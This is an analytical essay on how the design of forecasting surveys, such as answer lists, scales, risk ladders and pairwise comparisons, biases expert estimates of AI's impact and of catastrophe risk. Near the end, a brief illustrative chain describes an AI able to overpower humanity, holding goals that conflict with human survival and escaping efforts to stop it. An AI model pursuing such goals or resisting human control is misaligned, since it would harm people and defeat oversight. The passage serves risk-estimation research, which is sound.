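LEAP also asked how much AI will have changed society by the end of 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below. Murphy and colleagues offered six levels, from 5 to 10, and had respondents divide 100% among them. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026.

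| Level | Description | Examples in the question | Experts' average, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers | |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR | |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | 30% for levels 5 to 7 together |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% |
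| 10 | Event that defines an epoch | The rise of humans | 11% |

Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, with 34% for level 8, 23% for level 9 and 8.5% for level 10.

An equal split would give each level about 17%, and levels 9 and 10 together 33%. The experts gave those two levels 35%, which is about what a person with no opinion would give and would probably change if the list did. This doesn't mean they were guessing, since they gave level 8 about twice its equal share and level 10 clearly less than its share.

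The linear formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The table again assumes a weight of 0.25 on the equal split, but nobody has measured that weight for this question.

| List of levels | Levels 9 and 10 together | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six levels, as in LEAP | 35% | 11% |
| Levels 9 and 10 merged | 32% | not listed separately |
| Level 10 split in two | 37% | 14% |
| Levels 1 to 4 added | 32% | 9% |

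Level 10 combines very different futures. The question was about *net* impact on society, and AI could alter the fate of the planet by ending disease and poverty or by ending humanity. Listing these outcomes separately would be easy and would probably raise the total for level 10. The 11% is not the probability of a catastrophe, because it covers good outcomes as well as bad ones.

Murphy and colleagues found in the written explanations that most of the respondents who forecast a high impact thought AI had already passed levels 5 and 6. These respondents considered only four of the six levels possible, but the two low levels may still have drawn some probability away from the top. Without levels 5 and 6, an equal split across the levels would give levels 9 and 10 half of the total instead of a third.

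The level name "technology of the millennium" suggests something that comes along once in a thousand years, yet the examples include both the wheel and the Industrial Revolution. A person who focuses on the name will set a higher standard than one who focuses on the examples. Murphy and colleagues' summary compares level 9 to the printing press, which wasn't one of the question's examples and which many people would rank below agriculture. Readers of the summary may therefore picture a smaller change than the respondents did.

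These problems affect the change over time less than they affect the numbers themselves. Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The list was the same both times, so it can't have caused the increase. A constant pull toward equal shares would have made the increase look smaller. If equal shares had a weight of 0.25, the experts' underlying expectations would have risen by about 0.27 levels instead of 0.20.

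The institute considers the levels too subjective to resolve, so no one will score these forecasts and any error the list introduces will go uncorrected. The panel's vote in 2030 will at least show how well people predicted the scenario shares.

### From scenarios to the risk of a catastrophe

In May and June 2026, the LEAP panel estimated the probability of a catastrophe under the slow scenario for AI progress up to 2030, and again under the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), like the XPT, defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

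The institute's summary gives no figure for the moderate scenario, which the panel considered the most likely. We can still get a rough overall range by assuming that the risk after moderate progress lies somewhere between the other two. With the experts' scenario shares from 2025 as weights, and m for the risk after moderate progress, the total for 2100 is

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10%.

If m is 2%, the total is about 3.8%, and if m is 10%, it is about 7.8%.

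| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Combined range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3 to 0.7% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.9 to 3.9% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.8 to 7.8% |

An error in the scenario shares would affect the total for 2100 less than the missing figure for risk after moderate progress. Moving ten percentage points from slow to rapid adds only 0.8 points to the total, because the two risks differ by 8 points. Depending on the risk after moderate progress, the total could vary by about 4 points. With the economists' probabilities as weights, it ranges from 3.1 to 6.9%. So even if Bouchard is right about the slow scenario, the effect on this estimate is probably limited, unless the list also affected the risks that people assigned to each scenario.

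The calculation treats vote shares as probabilities, which they are not. It also combines shares from summer 2025 with risks from nearly a year later, after the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact. If the experts thought rapid progress more likely by then, the true range would be somewhat higher.

Multiplying group medians or averages could cause a larger error. Suppose half of a group gives rapid progress a 40% chance and, if rapid progress happens, gives a catastrophe an 18% chance, while the other half says 6% and 2%. The group averages are 23% and 10%, which multiply to 2.3%. Multiplying each person's own numbers before averaging gives 3.7%. The two results will differ whenever people who expect rapid progress also consider it more or less dangerous than others do. The institute has the individual answers and could multiply them person by person for everyone who took part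 in both waves.

The scenarios may also have directly influenced the risks people stated. Someone who sees slow and rapid progress side by side can easily conclude that the researchers expect two different answers, and may exaggerate the difference. The institute could test this by showing each respondent only one scenario, chosen at random. If the gap between 2% and 10% shrank, part of it would have come from showing the scenarios together.

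There is some evidence that the experts raised the danger from AI in the rapid scenario and left other dangers about where they were. For rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15%. AI made up about two-thirds of that, which leaves about 5% for other causes. For slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. This is again a calculation with medians, so the result is only suggestive.

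That separation depends on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated nuclear war or a pandemic as a separate danger. Two people could assign the same probability to the same war but give different answers because only one counts it as an AI catastrophe.

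## Which designs reduce the effects of partitions and ranges?

To judge a design meant to make answers depend less on the answer list or scale, it helps to ask whether it shrinks the difference between versions of a question, whether it brings answers closer to the truth when the truth is known, and whether anyone has tried it on questions about AI.

A design can make answers agree across versions without making them useful. If a form led everyone to give extinction 20% however the researcher divided the outcomes, the versions would agree perfectly but the answers would be worthless. Accuracy is a better standard, but researchers can measure it only on questions with known answers, such as temperatures and football scores. A design that works on those questions may still fail on questions about extinction.

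### Several versions, assigned at random

The simplest precaution is to write several partitions or ranges, give each respondent one of them at random and publish the results separately. Readers can then see how much the answers depend on the version. AI Impacts does something similar with its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, then averages the results from the two formats.

The averaging does less good than one might hope. Under the linear model of partition dependence, in which a person mixes her belief q with the equal share k/n, the average over several versions is

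average answer = w × (average of k/n) + (1 − w) × q.

Averaging across versions does not reduce w, the weight on the equal split. It replaces one equal share with the mean of several, which spreads the bias over the versions without removing any of it. The result would be accurate only if that mean happened to match the person's belief. For an outcome that someone considers 2% likely, the lists would need about 50 options.

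Averaging can even make the estimate worse. In the inflation experiment by Becker and colleagues, the probability of deflation averages 14% over the five positions of the scale. The standard version's 9% is closer to what people said when the researchers asked them directly.

The differences between versions are more useful than their average, because they show how strong the pull is.

### How to split the five-outcome question

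ESPAI's question about the long-run impact of AI would be a good place to start, since every respondent has so far seen the same five options. AI Impacts could randomly assign four versions:

- the original list
- a list that divides "extremely bad" into human extinction, permanent disempowerment and other extremely bad outcomes
- a list that divides "extremely good" into three kinds of good outcome
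- the original list, with the three kinds of disaster named inside the single option "extremely bad"

The total for extremely bad outcomes refers to the same event in all four. The 2023 means, 9% on the list and 16.2% in the blank, give a rough idea of what to expect if partition dependence caused the whole gap between them.

| Version | Equal share of extremely bad outcomes | Predicted mean, linear model | Predicted mean, log-odds model |
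|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 1 in 5 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Bad outcomes divided | 3 in 7 | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Good outcomes divided | 1 in 7 | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Disasters named in one option | 1 in 5 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

If splitting the bad outcomes into separate options raised their total but naming them inside one option did not, the increase would come from the number of options, and the best explanation would be that respondents tend toward giving each option an equal share. If both changes raised the total equally, respondents had probably overlooked some kinds of disaster, so the higher answer would be better informed and the original 9% would be too low.

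If answers did not differ between versions, the gap between the list and the blank must have another cause. With the weaker pull that the 2022 answers imply, the divided list would have raised the mean from 14% to only about 15.3%.

With as many respondents as in 2023, each version would go to about 676 people. If their answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is a guess, the survey could reliably detect differences as small as about 2.3 points. This is enough to detect the predicted effect of dividing the bad outcomes, but not that of dividing the good ones.

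Even if the experiment clearly showed that the list inflates the answers, it would not show by how much. The two models predict nearly identical answers for every version, but the linear model puts the average underlying belief at 5.5% and the log-odds model puts it at 4.0%.

### Subtracting one answer from another

Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a correction that needs only one version of the survey, but several yes-or-no questions. In the linear model, the answer to a yes-or-no question about an event A is

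P(A) = w/2 + (1 − w) × q(A).

The term w/2 is the pull toward 50%, and it is the same for every event. Suppose B is a wider event that includes A. Subtracting one answer from the other removes the constant:

P(B) − P(A) = (1 − w) × (q(B) − q(A)).

The difference estimates the probability that B happens without A. Clemen and Ulu call the underlying property *interior additivity* because it concerns the intervals inside a range, not the two at its ends.

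The researcher who gives AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 might also give it a 4% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity and a 10% chance of killing more than a million people. With w at 0.2, she would answer 11.6%, 13.2% and 18% to the three yes-or-no questions.

| Deaths caused by AI by 2100 | Her belief | Calculated from her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a million | 90% | 100 − 18 = 82% |
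| A million to 1% of humanity | 6% | 18 − 13.2 = 4.8% |
| 1% to 10% of humanity | 2% | 13.2 − 11.6 = 1.6% |
| More than 10% of humanity | 2% | 11.6% |

The estimates for the two inner intervals are a fifth too low because the factor 1 − w remains, but their ratio is correct. The estimate for the outermost interval is nearly six times too high because there is no answer for a higher death toll to subtract, so it keeps the full 10 points of pull. Interior additivity works best for moderate outcomes and fails for the most extreme one, which matters most in a survey about catastrophe.

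An analyst can correct for this by estimating w, for example by asking the respondent directly for the probability that AI will kill between 1% and 10% of humanity. By the same formula, she would answer 11.6%, 10 percentage points more than the 1.6% found by subtraction. The gap equals w/2, so w is 0.2. Solving the first equation for q then recovers her 2% for the outermost interval.

But the corrected probability of the worst outcome is very sensitive to the estimate of w. Estimating w at 0.18 instead of 0.2 gives 3.2%, and estimating it at 0.22 gives 0.8%. For the 1%-to-10% interval, the same errors move the corrected figure only between 1.95% and 2.05%.

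The linear model is also least believable at the far end, because it puts a floor of 10% under every yes-or-no answer. If the pull acts on log-odds instead, with the same w of 0.2, subtracting one answer from another no longer cancels it. The interval from 1% to 10% would then get 3.0% instead of 2%, and the outermost interval would get 4.3%.

Clemen and Ulu report experimental support for their model but call the evidence that the method reduces partition dependence preliminary. A good test of accuracy would be to ask people for the chance of at most three heads in ten coin tosses and the chance of at most four, since the difference should equal the chance of exactly four. For AI, the method would be easy to add to any survey that already asks about nested events, as the XPT did with extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity. It would improve estimates of the chance of a catastrophe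 that stops short of extinction, but not of extinction itself.

### Answers that depend on earlier answers

Asking many related questions creates a new difficulty. People remember what they said before. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, treat a stated probability as a mixture of the expert's actual belief, the equal split and two influences from earlier answers:

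stated probability = a × belief + b × equal split + c × last answer + d × implied answer + random error,

where the four weights total 1. The final report on the research project, which Grantome, a database of research grants, reproduces, explains the two kinds of *carryover*. People may give a number close to their last one, whatever the new question asks. Or they may calculate what their earlier answers imply and give that.

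The second habit can hide the bias, even though it looks like good reasoning. The researcher above has already answered 13.2% for more than 1% of humanity and 11.6% for more than 10%. When the survey asks about the interval between them, she can subtract and get 1.6%. If she gives that answer, an analyst who does the same subtraction will find no difference and conclude that there is no pull. If she moves only halfway towards 1.6% and writes 6.6%, the analyst will estimate w as 0.1 instead of 0.2, and "correct" the probability of the worst outcome to 7.3% instead of 2%.

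To separate these influences, a survey has to vary the partition, so that the equal split changes while the belief stays the same, and the order of the questions, so that the same question follows different answers. A range divided into four intervals has three independent beliefs and three independent weights to estimate, so each person has to answer at least six questions where an ordinary survey asks one, and in practice more, because answers also vary at random. Using the same weights for several topics would reduce the number of questions, but the pull may well differ from topic to topic, as it did for the NASDAQ and Jakarta indexes.

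The project team estimated the weights by least squares from the answers of students and a broader group of web survey respondents. Partition dependence and carryover appeared for most questions and most people. Prava and colleagues found that the order of the questions matters, as does whether they appear on the same page. According to the project report, careful ordering and formatting reduced both biases but did not eliminate them. The report gives no figure for how much closer the corrected probabilities came to the truth. It recommends comparing stated and corrected probabilities to see whether a conclusion depends on the correction. This comparison is sensible for AI surveys too, because if a policy looks worthwhile at both 2% and 12%, the decision does not depend on the exact value of w.

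The coin-toss data show that a correction measured on one list of options can be wrong for another. In Suleymanov's fitted model, people judged five heads 1.16 times as likely as four when all eleven numbers had their own option, and 1.49 times as likely on a list with five options. The true ratio is 1.2, so applying either list's correction to the other would have moved the estimate further from the truth.

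The project team had clearer success with a different problem, experts' habit of giving intervals that are too narrow. They asked experts about quantities with known values, measured how often the true values fell outside the stated intervals, and widened the intervals until they contained the true values as often as they should. They tried this on experts' estimates of how well buildings hold heat, and the widened intervals also did better on data they had not used to calculate the correction. The upper and lower limits needed quite different adjustments.

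LEAP could do the same with its forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue as those questions resolve. The correction would apply to similar forecasts, but extending it to forecasts of extinction would mean assuming that people misjudge the probability of extinction in the same way they misjudge next year's revenue.

### Do people judge better when they fill in the whole range?

The psychologists Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge designed a format called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). It shows every possible value, grouped into ranges, and people divide 100% among the ranges. An analyst can then calculate a 90% interval by starting with the most probable range and adding neighboring ranges until the total reaches 90%. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), they compared SPIES with two common alternatives: asking people for a 90% interval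 directly, and asking them for the 5% and 95% quantiles separately.

| What people estimated | Direct 90% interval | Two quantiles | SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month (103 people) | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington in a month (116 people) | 29% | not tested | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected (334 people) | 54% | not tested | 77% |

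*Share of intervals that contained the true value. A well-calibrated person would score 90%.*

SPIES had the highest hit rate every time, although the midpoints of people's intervals were no closer to the truth. In the study of presidents, the hit rate rose because the intervals doubled in width, from 18 years to 36.

That is a reason for caution, because a pull toward equal shares also widens intervals. The form for presidents listed the ten decades of the 20th century. Someone who knew nothing about American history and gave each decade 10% would have produced a 90-year interval and been right about nine times in ten. Partition dependence therefore improves the hit rate when people start out overconfident, so a better hit rate can't show that SPIES reduces the effect of the partition.

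The Washington experiment tested that effect more directly by varying the form. The main ranges covered either 100 or 200 degrees Fahrenheit, in either 10 or 20 steps. Doubling the number of steps led people to use about 6.4 of them instead of 4.2, which is less than double, so their intervals still depended on the form. Respondents to the inflation questions behaved similarly when the bins became wider or narrower.

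Two of the forms had 10-degree steps and differed only in how far the scale extended. The average interval was 33.4 degrees wide on the short scale and 33.5 on the long one. This suggests that step width matters more than the ends of the scale, at least when the extra steps cover temperatures that nobody expects in Washington. But with only about 23 people per form, the experiment could have missed a sizable difference.

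### The trouble with filling every box

*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) reports experiments that cast doubt on the reason SPIES seems to work. Hu and Simmons suspected that people put probability into some ranges only because the form offers them. In two studies, some participants first marked which of nine ranges could contain a basketball team's score, then divided 100% among all nine. In the two studies, 62% and 65% of these participants gave some probability to a range they had not marked as possible.

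Hu and Simmons tested whether the format makes people less confident by measuring confidence in the same way for everyone. Participants predicted a score and then said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the result. Those who had filled in the whole range gave probabilities about 5 percentage points *higher* than those who had not. Just marking the possible ranges made no clear difference.

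Across ten preregistered studies, assigning probabilities across the range of outcomes sometimes had no effect on confidence and usually raised it slightly. Hu and Simmons had expected it to lower confidence. Their explanation is that people assign most of the probability to the ranges near their first guess, and seeing it concentrated there persuades them that the guess was right. The extra confidence was unjustified. In an earlier study, football fans put the chance that their predictions were close enough at 60% on average, but only 38% were.

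Hu and Simmons did replicate the finding that SPIES produces wider intervals. The two results are compatible if SPIES adds a little probability at the edges without making people less sure of their best guess. Haran and colleagues' one piece of evidence for a deeper change was that people gave wider intervals in the ordinary format after using SPIES, but Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this in a cleaner test.

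In AI surveys, the points given to the most extreme outcomes matter most. If a list of death tolls ends with "more than 10% of humanity", some respondents will give that outcome a few points even though they would call it impossible if asked. A simple check would be to have a random half of respondents mark the outcomes they consider possible before they divide the 100%. Answers that give points to an unmarked outcome would need a second look, because the respondent might have left it unmarked to mean "nearly impossible".

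Hu and Simmons tested only members of the public recruited online, and the effect on confidence faded over successive predictions, so AI experts who fill in many such forms may react differently. SPIES also remains a method for estimating quantities. Haran and colleagues left events that either happen or don't, such as an earthquake damaging a building, to later research. Extinction is such an event. They considered the method too "time consuming for many everyday estimates".

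### Quantiles and limits that people set themselves

A quantile question shows no list of ranges, so respondents can't split their probability evenly across one. The fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI work this way. But the intervals people give are usually too narrow, as they were for the temperatures in Pittsburgh.

People asked for a 90% interval may not be trying to give a range that would contain the truth 90% of the time. A LessWrong post that Mandelkern co-wrote argues that asking for an interval encourages people to sacrifice accuracy to be informative. Suppose three candidates for mayor have a 45%, 35% and 20% chance of winning. Someone who wants to be right should guess "one of the three", but that tells the listener nothing, so most people would name the favorite. Similarly, an expert who says that advanced AI will arrive between 2030 and 2045 may be offering a useful guess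 rather than a range she is 90% sure of. If so, analysts should not read the remaining 10% as her probability for everything outside the range.

Another approach is to ask respondents for the lowest and highest values they consider plausible before showing them any scale. The survey software then divides the interval between those limits into ranges. Because respondents have not seen a scale, the designer's choice of endpoints cannot influence their limits. If a respondent sets the limits at her own 5% and 95% quantiles, a tendency to assign equal probability to each range can only redistribute the middle 90% of her probability.

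Letting people set their own limits avoids inflating the tails, but people tend to set the limits too close together, which leaves too little probability in the tails. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that asking for the upper and lower limits in separate questions helps modestly. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin had a computer propose a range instead. The person says how likely the range is to contain the true value, and the program widens or narrows it until her answer matches the target probability. According to Haran and colleagues, this method made people less overconfident, but they went back to narrow intervals as soon as they used the ordinary format again.

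Self-set limits also make answers harder to combine. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* notes that experts think about the same problem in different ways and that forcing a common partition on them could make their answers less informative, so it offers a mathematical method for combining answers based on their own partitions. But no method can recover detail that an expert never supplied. If one expert's highest limit for deaths caused by AI is ten million and another's is a tenth of humanity, the first has said almost nothing about extinction. The survey then has to ask her about it separately, and the yes-or-no question again pulls answers toward 50%.

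Letting each respondent set their own limits used to require an interviewer. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, compared face-to-face interviews with an interactive online survey, using student volunteers and questions on subjects such as YouTube and basketball attendance. Where the two were directly comparable, she found no significant difference in central estimates, overconfidence or accuracy. A large AI survey could therefore probably use self-set limits without hiring interviewers, though results from students answering such questions may not hold for experts forecasting extinction.

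### Showing people what their answers imply

*Coherence feedback* shows a person what her earlier answers imply under another partition and lets her revise them. Someone who assigned 9% to "extremely bad" outcomes on ESPAI's list and then 16% to extinction or disempowerment in the blank would see both numbers side by side, with a note that the first outcome includes the second. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used a form of this on AI questions when they let participants revise conflicting growth forecasts.

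Feedback will almost always make versions agree, because respondents are shown the disagreement and asked to remove it. Agreement is therefore not evidence that feedback works. The respondent above could make her answers agree by raising the first to 16%, lowering the second to 9% or changing both to 12%. If her belief is 5.5%, as the linear model suggests for the average respondent, all three revisions would leave her answers too high.

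The first answer will probably also act as an anchor. The project report on carryover found that experts try to be consistent with their previous judgments even when those judgments are flawed, and respondents who get feedback are told to be consistent in this way. AI Impacts could measure the anchor by giving a random half of respondents the list first and the rest the blank first, then showing everyone the same feedback. If the feedback helped people recover a settled belief, both groups should end up with the same answers. If final answers were lower among those who saw the list first, the feedback would mostly be preserving the first answer.

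The wording of the feedback could itself create an anchor. A message such as "your answers imply a 16% chance of an extremely bad outcome" repeats a number that the respondent may have given with little thought, and makes it look like a result. A safer design would state the rule that the answers violate and leave both boxes empty for new answers.

The added time is modest for one question but grows quickly over a whole survey. If each person took one minute to read the feedback and revise, the 2,704 people who answered the list question in 2023 would have needed 45 hours in total. Five outcomes can form 15 different yes-or-no questions, so checking every possible regrouping would add 15 minutes per person at that pace. Checking only the pair that matters, the worst outcome on the list and the same outcome in a fill-in-the-blank question, would add about a minute.

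## Which designs work for very small probabilities?

A percentage scale puts 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million at practically the same spot, and the designs above do little to separate them. In 2000 Steven Woloshin and colleagues tried to fix this for health risks by drawing a magnifying glass over the bottom of a 0 to 100% scale. Inside the glass, the range from 0 to 1% had logarithmic spacing, while the rest of the scale stayed linear.

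In one study, 207 people judged six events on a magnifying-glass scale, on two linear scales and in a "1 in X" format, and were asked again about two weeks later. Their median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on a linear scale and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnifying-glass scale.

To check validity, the researchers compared the order in which people ranked the six events with the order implied by their answers. With the magnifier, the correlation between the two orders was 0.72, and the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.55. The linear scales did about as well. The "1 in X" format did worse on every measure, and people found it very difficult to use. The Forecasting Research Institute used that format to get its median of 1 in 30 million from college graduates, so this is one more reason to distrust the number.

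These measures can't show whether anyone's numbers are right, because a person who overstates every risk a thousandfold can still rank the events perfectly and give the same answers two weeks later. We know the magnifier helped with sextuplets because 1 in 100 is plainly far too high, but nobody can say in advance that the lower answer is better for AI extinction.

Studies disagree on whether the magnifier lowers only the answers that ought to be low. Woloshin and colleagues found that it left estimates for common events, such as catching a cold, unchanged. But *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) found that undergraduates gave lower answers with the magnifier for both likely and unlikely events. Hypertension patients also gave lower answers with it when they judged their own risk of a heart attack or stroke. The difference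 between the scales disappeared when students were told the actual risk, but no one knows the actual risk for AI.

The mixed spacing can also mislead. IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale* warns that people may see a fall from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 as equal to a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The first fall removes 9 percentage points of risk, while the second removes 0.9.

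A follow-up question avoids putting two kinds of spacing on one scale. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people on an ordinary linear scale how likely they were to catch swine flu and to die if they caught it. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% then got a question with more options in that range. Fewer people ended up answering zero, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and self-reported behavior. This predictive improvement is stronger evidence of validity than a ranking, because it compares the answers with something other than probability judgments.

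An AI survey could easily copy this follow-up, and it would show what the superforecasters who entered 0 meant. It would not help a respondent who believes 0.01% but ends up answering 3%, because she would never see the finer options. Sending everyone who answers below 10% to the follow-up would show her those options, but it would also hint to more people that a lower answer is expected.

### Ladders inform people and pull them down

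A risk ladder is a column of probabilities with a familiar event beside each one, usually with equal steps for each factor of ten. It gives people some idea of what 1 in 300,000 means. Persoskie and Downs (2015) tested ladders and simpler lists of comparison risks in three experiments, reported in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*.

The response format, such as "1 in X" or "X in 100,000", strongly affected the size of people's estimates. Showing people a ladder or comparison risks didn't weaken this effect or make their estimates agree better with the ratings they gave on other kinds of scale. The comparison risks did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates for more likely hazards less.

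That last result is the best argument for giving examples, but it comes from hazards that are in fact rare, so the examples may have improved the answers simply by lowering them. In a 1997 experiment at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, students read a brochure about a hazard they were asked to imagine in their homes. Those who saw a ladder judged the risk lower than those who didn't, even though both groups were given a level of the hazard to assess.

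A linear percentage scale crowds small probabilities together, so a person who believes the probability is 1 in 50,000 can hardly record it. A ladder with very low values lets her record it, but those values also suggest to people without a firm view that a sensible answer would be very low. Removing the rare events from the ladder removes that suggestion, but also the help for people who do believe the probability is very small.

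Random assignment can at least show how strong the hint is. One group could get a ladder that ends at 1 in 10,000 and another a ladder that ends at 1 in 100 million. Both ladders have room for answers above 1 in 1,000, so the share of such answers should be the same in both groups. If the share is smaller in the group with the longer ladder, the extra rungs are lowering people's answers.

Letting people choose their answer format and then converting the results is risky. Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson, in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, had people convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and found several kinds of bias in the conversions.

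### Testing the format and the examples separately

Randomly assigning new respondents to four forms could show whether the format or the examples lowered the graduates' median probability of AI extinction from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million. The table shows the expected medians under four explanations of the original drop.

| Cause of the drop | Percent, no examples | Percent, examples | "1 in X", no examples | "1 in X", examples |
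|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format alone | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Examples alone | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |
| Both, by equal factors | 1 in 50 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 30 million |
| Only the combination | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

If the group with both changes gave a median well above 1 in 30 million, part of the original drop probably came from asking the same people twice.

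The experiment wouldn't need many people, because the effect to explain is so large. If the answers have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, which is a guess, 912 people divided equally among the forms would be enough to reliably detect a fourfold effect of either change, or a thirteenfold difference in the examples' effect between the two formats. Even 80 superforecasters could be enough to detect an effect of about 75-fold, and so to test whether their answers would fall a thousandfold, as the institute's critic thought possible.

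The forms should also include several events with known frequencies that aren't among the examples, some rare and others with probabilities of 5 or 10%. The examples are worth using for AI if they improve the answers for rare events without changing the answers for the others. If they lower the answers for 10% events to 1%, they would also make people understate a real 10% risk of extinction.

### Is it likelier than being killed by lightning?

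Respondents could also compare risks instead of writing a number. In its 2023 research plan, described by Morris, the institute proposed naming an event such as a lightning strike and asking whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Further comparisons would narrow the range.

The researcher who gives AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 says this is more likely than death by lightning, at 1 in 300,000, and more likely than drawing the one red ball from a bag of 1,000. She then says it is less likely than drawing the red ball from a bag of 10, more likely than from a bag of 100, and less likely than from a bag of 30. These answers place her probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30. In general, if the search starts with a range from 1 in a billion to certainty, five well-placed comparisons narrow it to a range whose top is about twice its bottom.

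People seem to be fairly good at ordering risks. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman had 3,000 Americans compare 100 life-threatening risks in pairs and found a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual mortality. His respondents ranked terrorism near bicycle accidents and tornadoes as a cause of death, even though they wanted the government to give it very high priority. But people can learn about most of these risks from their own communities, as Friedman points out, and they can't learn about an AI catastrophe that way because nobody has seen one.

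*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) suggests that judgments about which of two events is more likely may be robust, because small random disturbances rarely reverse them. But it also notes that ordinary judgments of this kind routinely violate even basic rules of probability, and that checking them all is hopeless, because five basic outcomes can form 32 different events, which make 496 pairs.

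Comparisons with familiar events can mislead when respondents misjudge how likely those events are. If a respondent thinks lightning kills 1 person in 10,000 and calls AI extinction less likely than that, an analyst who uses the true figure will record a belief below 1 in 300,000. Telling her the true figure gives her an example again, which may lower her answer. Comparisons with drawing a particular ball from a bag avoid this misunderstanding because everyone can see the odds, but a bag of ten million balls is hard to imagine.

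The probability wheel, a disk in two colors, is a traditional tool for such comparisons. According to *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021), an expert chooses between winning a prize if the wheel lands on one color and winning it if the event happens, and the interviewer adjusts the size of the winning slice until the expert has no preference. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, that slice would be 0.036 degrees wide, too thin to see on most wheels. The method fails for extinction, because nobody could collect a prize for it and everyone should therefore prefer the wheel. An interviewer would have to drop the prize and ask whether extinction or the wheel landing on the chosen color is more likely.

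The choice of first comparison can still affect answers to indirect questions. If respondents are first asked to compare the outcome with being struck by lightning and hastily answer "less likely", all their later answers stay below 1 in 300,000. The review's claim that indirect questions clearly remove range-frequency effects because they don't mention probabilities is therefore too strong. Starting half the respondents with a coin toss and half with lightning would show whether the first comparison changes their final estimates.

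Results are mixed for estimates of quantities. Bisection, in which a person repeatedly splits a range into equally likely halves, worked better than fixed intervals for four weather forecasters in Denver. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts that when 72 students estimated temperatures in Palo Alto, their answers fit the historical record better with fixed intervals.

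Respondents can also say how many times as likely one outcome is as another. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons* describes a method that combines these ratios using geometric means. Suppose someone says that no catastrophe is 50 times as likely as a catastrophe short of extinction, which is 10 times as likely as extinction. These answers imply that no catastrophe is 500 times as likely as extinction, but when asked directly, she says 1,000. Combining her answers gives a ratio of about 794 and a 0.12% probability of extinction. But a common version of pairwise comparison uses a scale from 1 to 9. With only two outcomes, the most extreme answer on that scale is 9 to 1, so respondents can't give extinction a probability below 10%.

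The institute also planned to test top forecasters in simulated worlds, where the true probabilities are known. This would be the most informative test, because a simulation, unlike real history, can be run a million times. As of December 2026, the institute doesn't appear to have published results from the project.

### Chains of steps and lists of routes

Another way to avoid tiny numbers is to break a catastrophe into steps. A survey might ask for the probability that, before 2100:

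1. someone builds AI capable of overpowering humanity
2. it has goals that conflict with human survival, given step 1
3. its developers deploy it anyway, given steps 1 and 2
4. people fail to stop it, given steps 1 to 3
5. it kills more than a tenth of humanity, given all the rest.

Multiplying the five answers gives the probability of a catastrophe by this route. Answering 50% at every step gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, while answering 60% gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Few people could defend 60% over 50% for any of these steps, yet the difference multiplies the final answer by 2.5.

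Karger and colleagues proposed diagrams of this kind in 2022 to help people reach tiny probabilities in smaller steps. The approach looks promising under the linear model of partition dependence. Someone who believes the probability is 3.1% and puts a weight of 0.2 on an equal split would answer 12.5% to a single yes-or-no question. If she instead answers five steps and believes each has a probability of 50%, the pull toward 50% doesn't change her answers, which multiply to 3.1%. When the probabilities at each step are far from 50%, the small errors compound.

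| Belief at each step | True product | Answer at each step, w = 0.2 | Product of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 18% | 0.019% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 50% | 3.1% |
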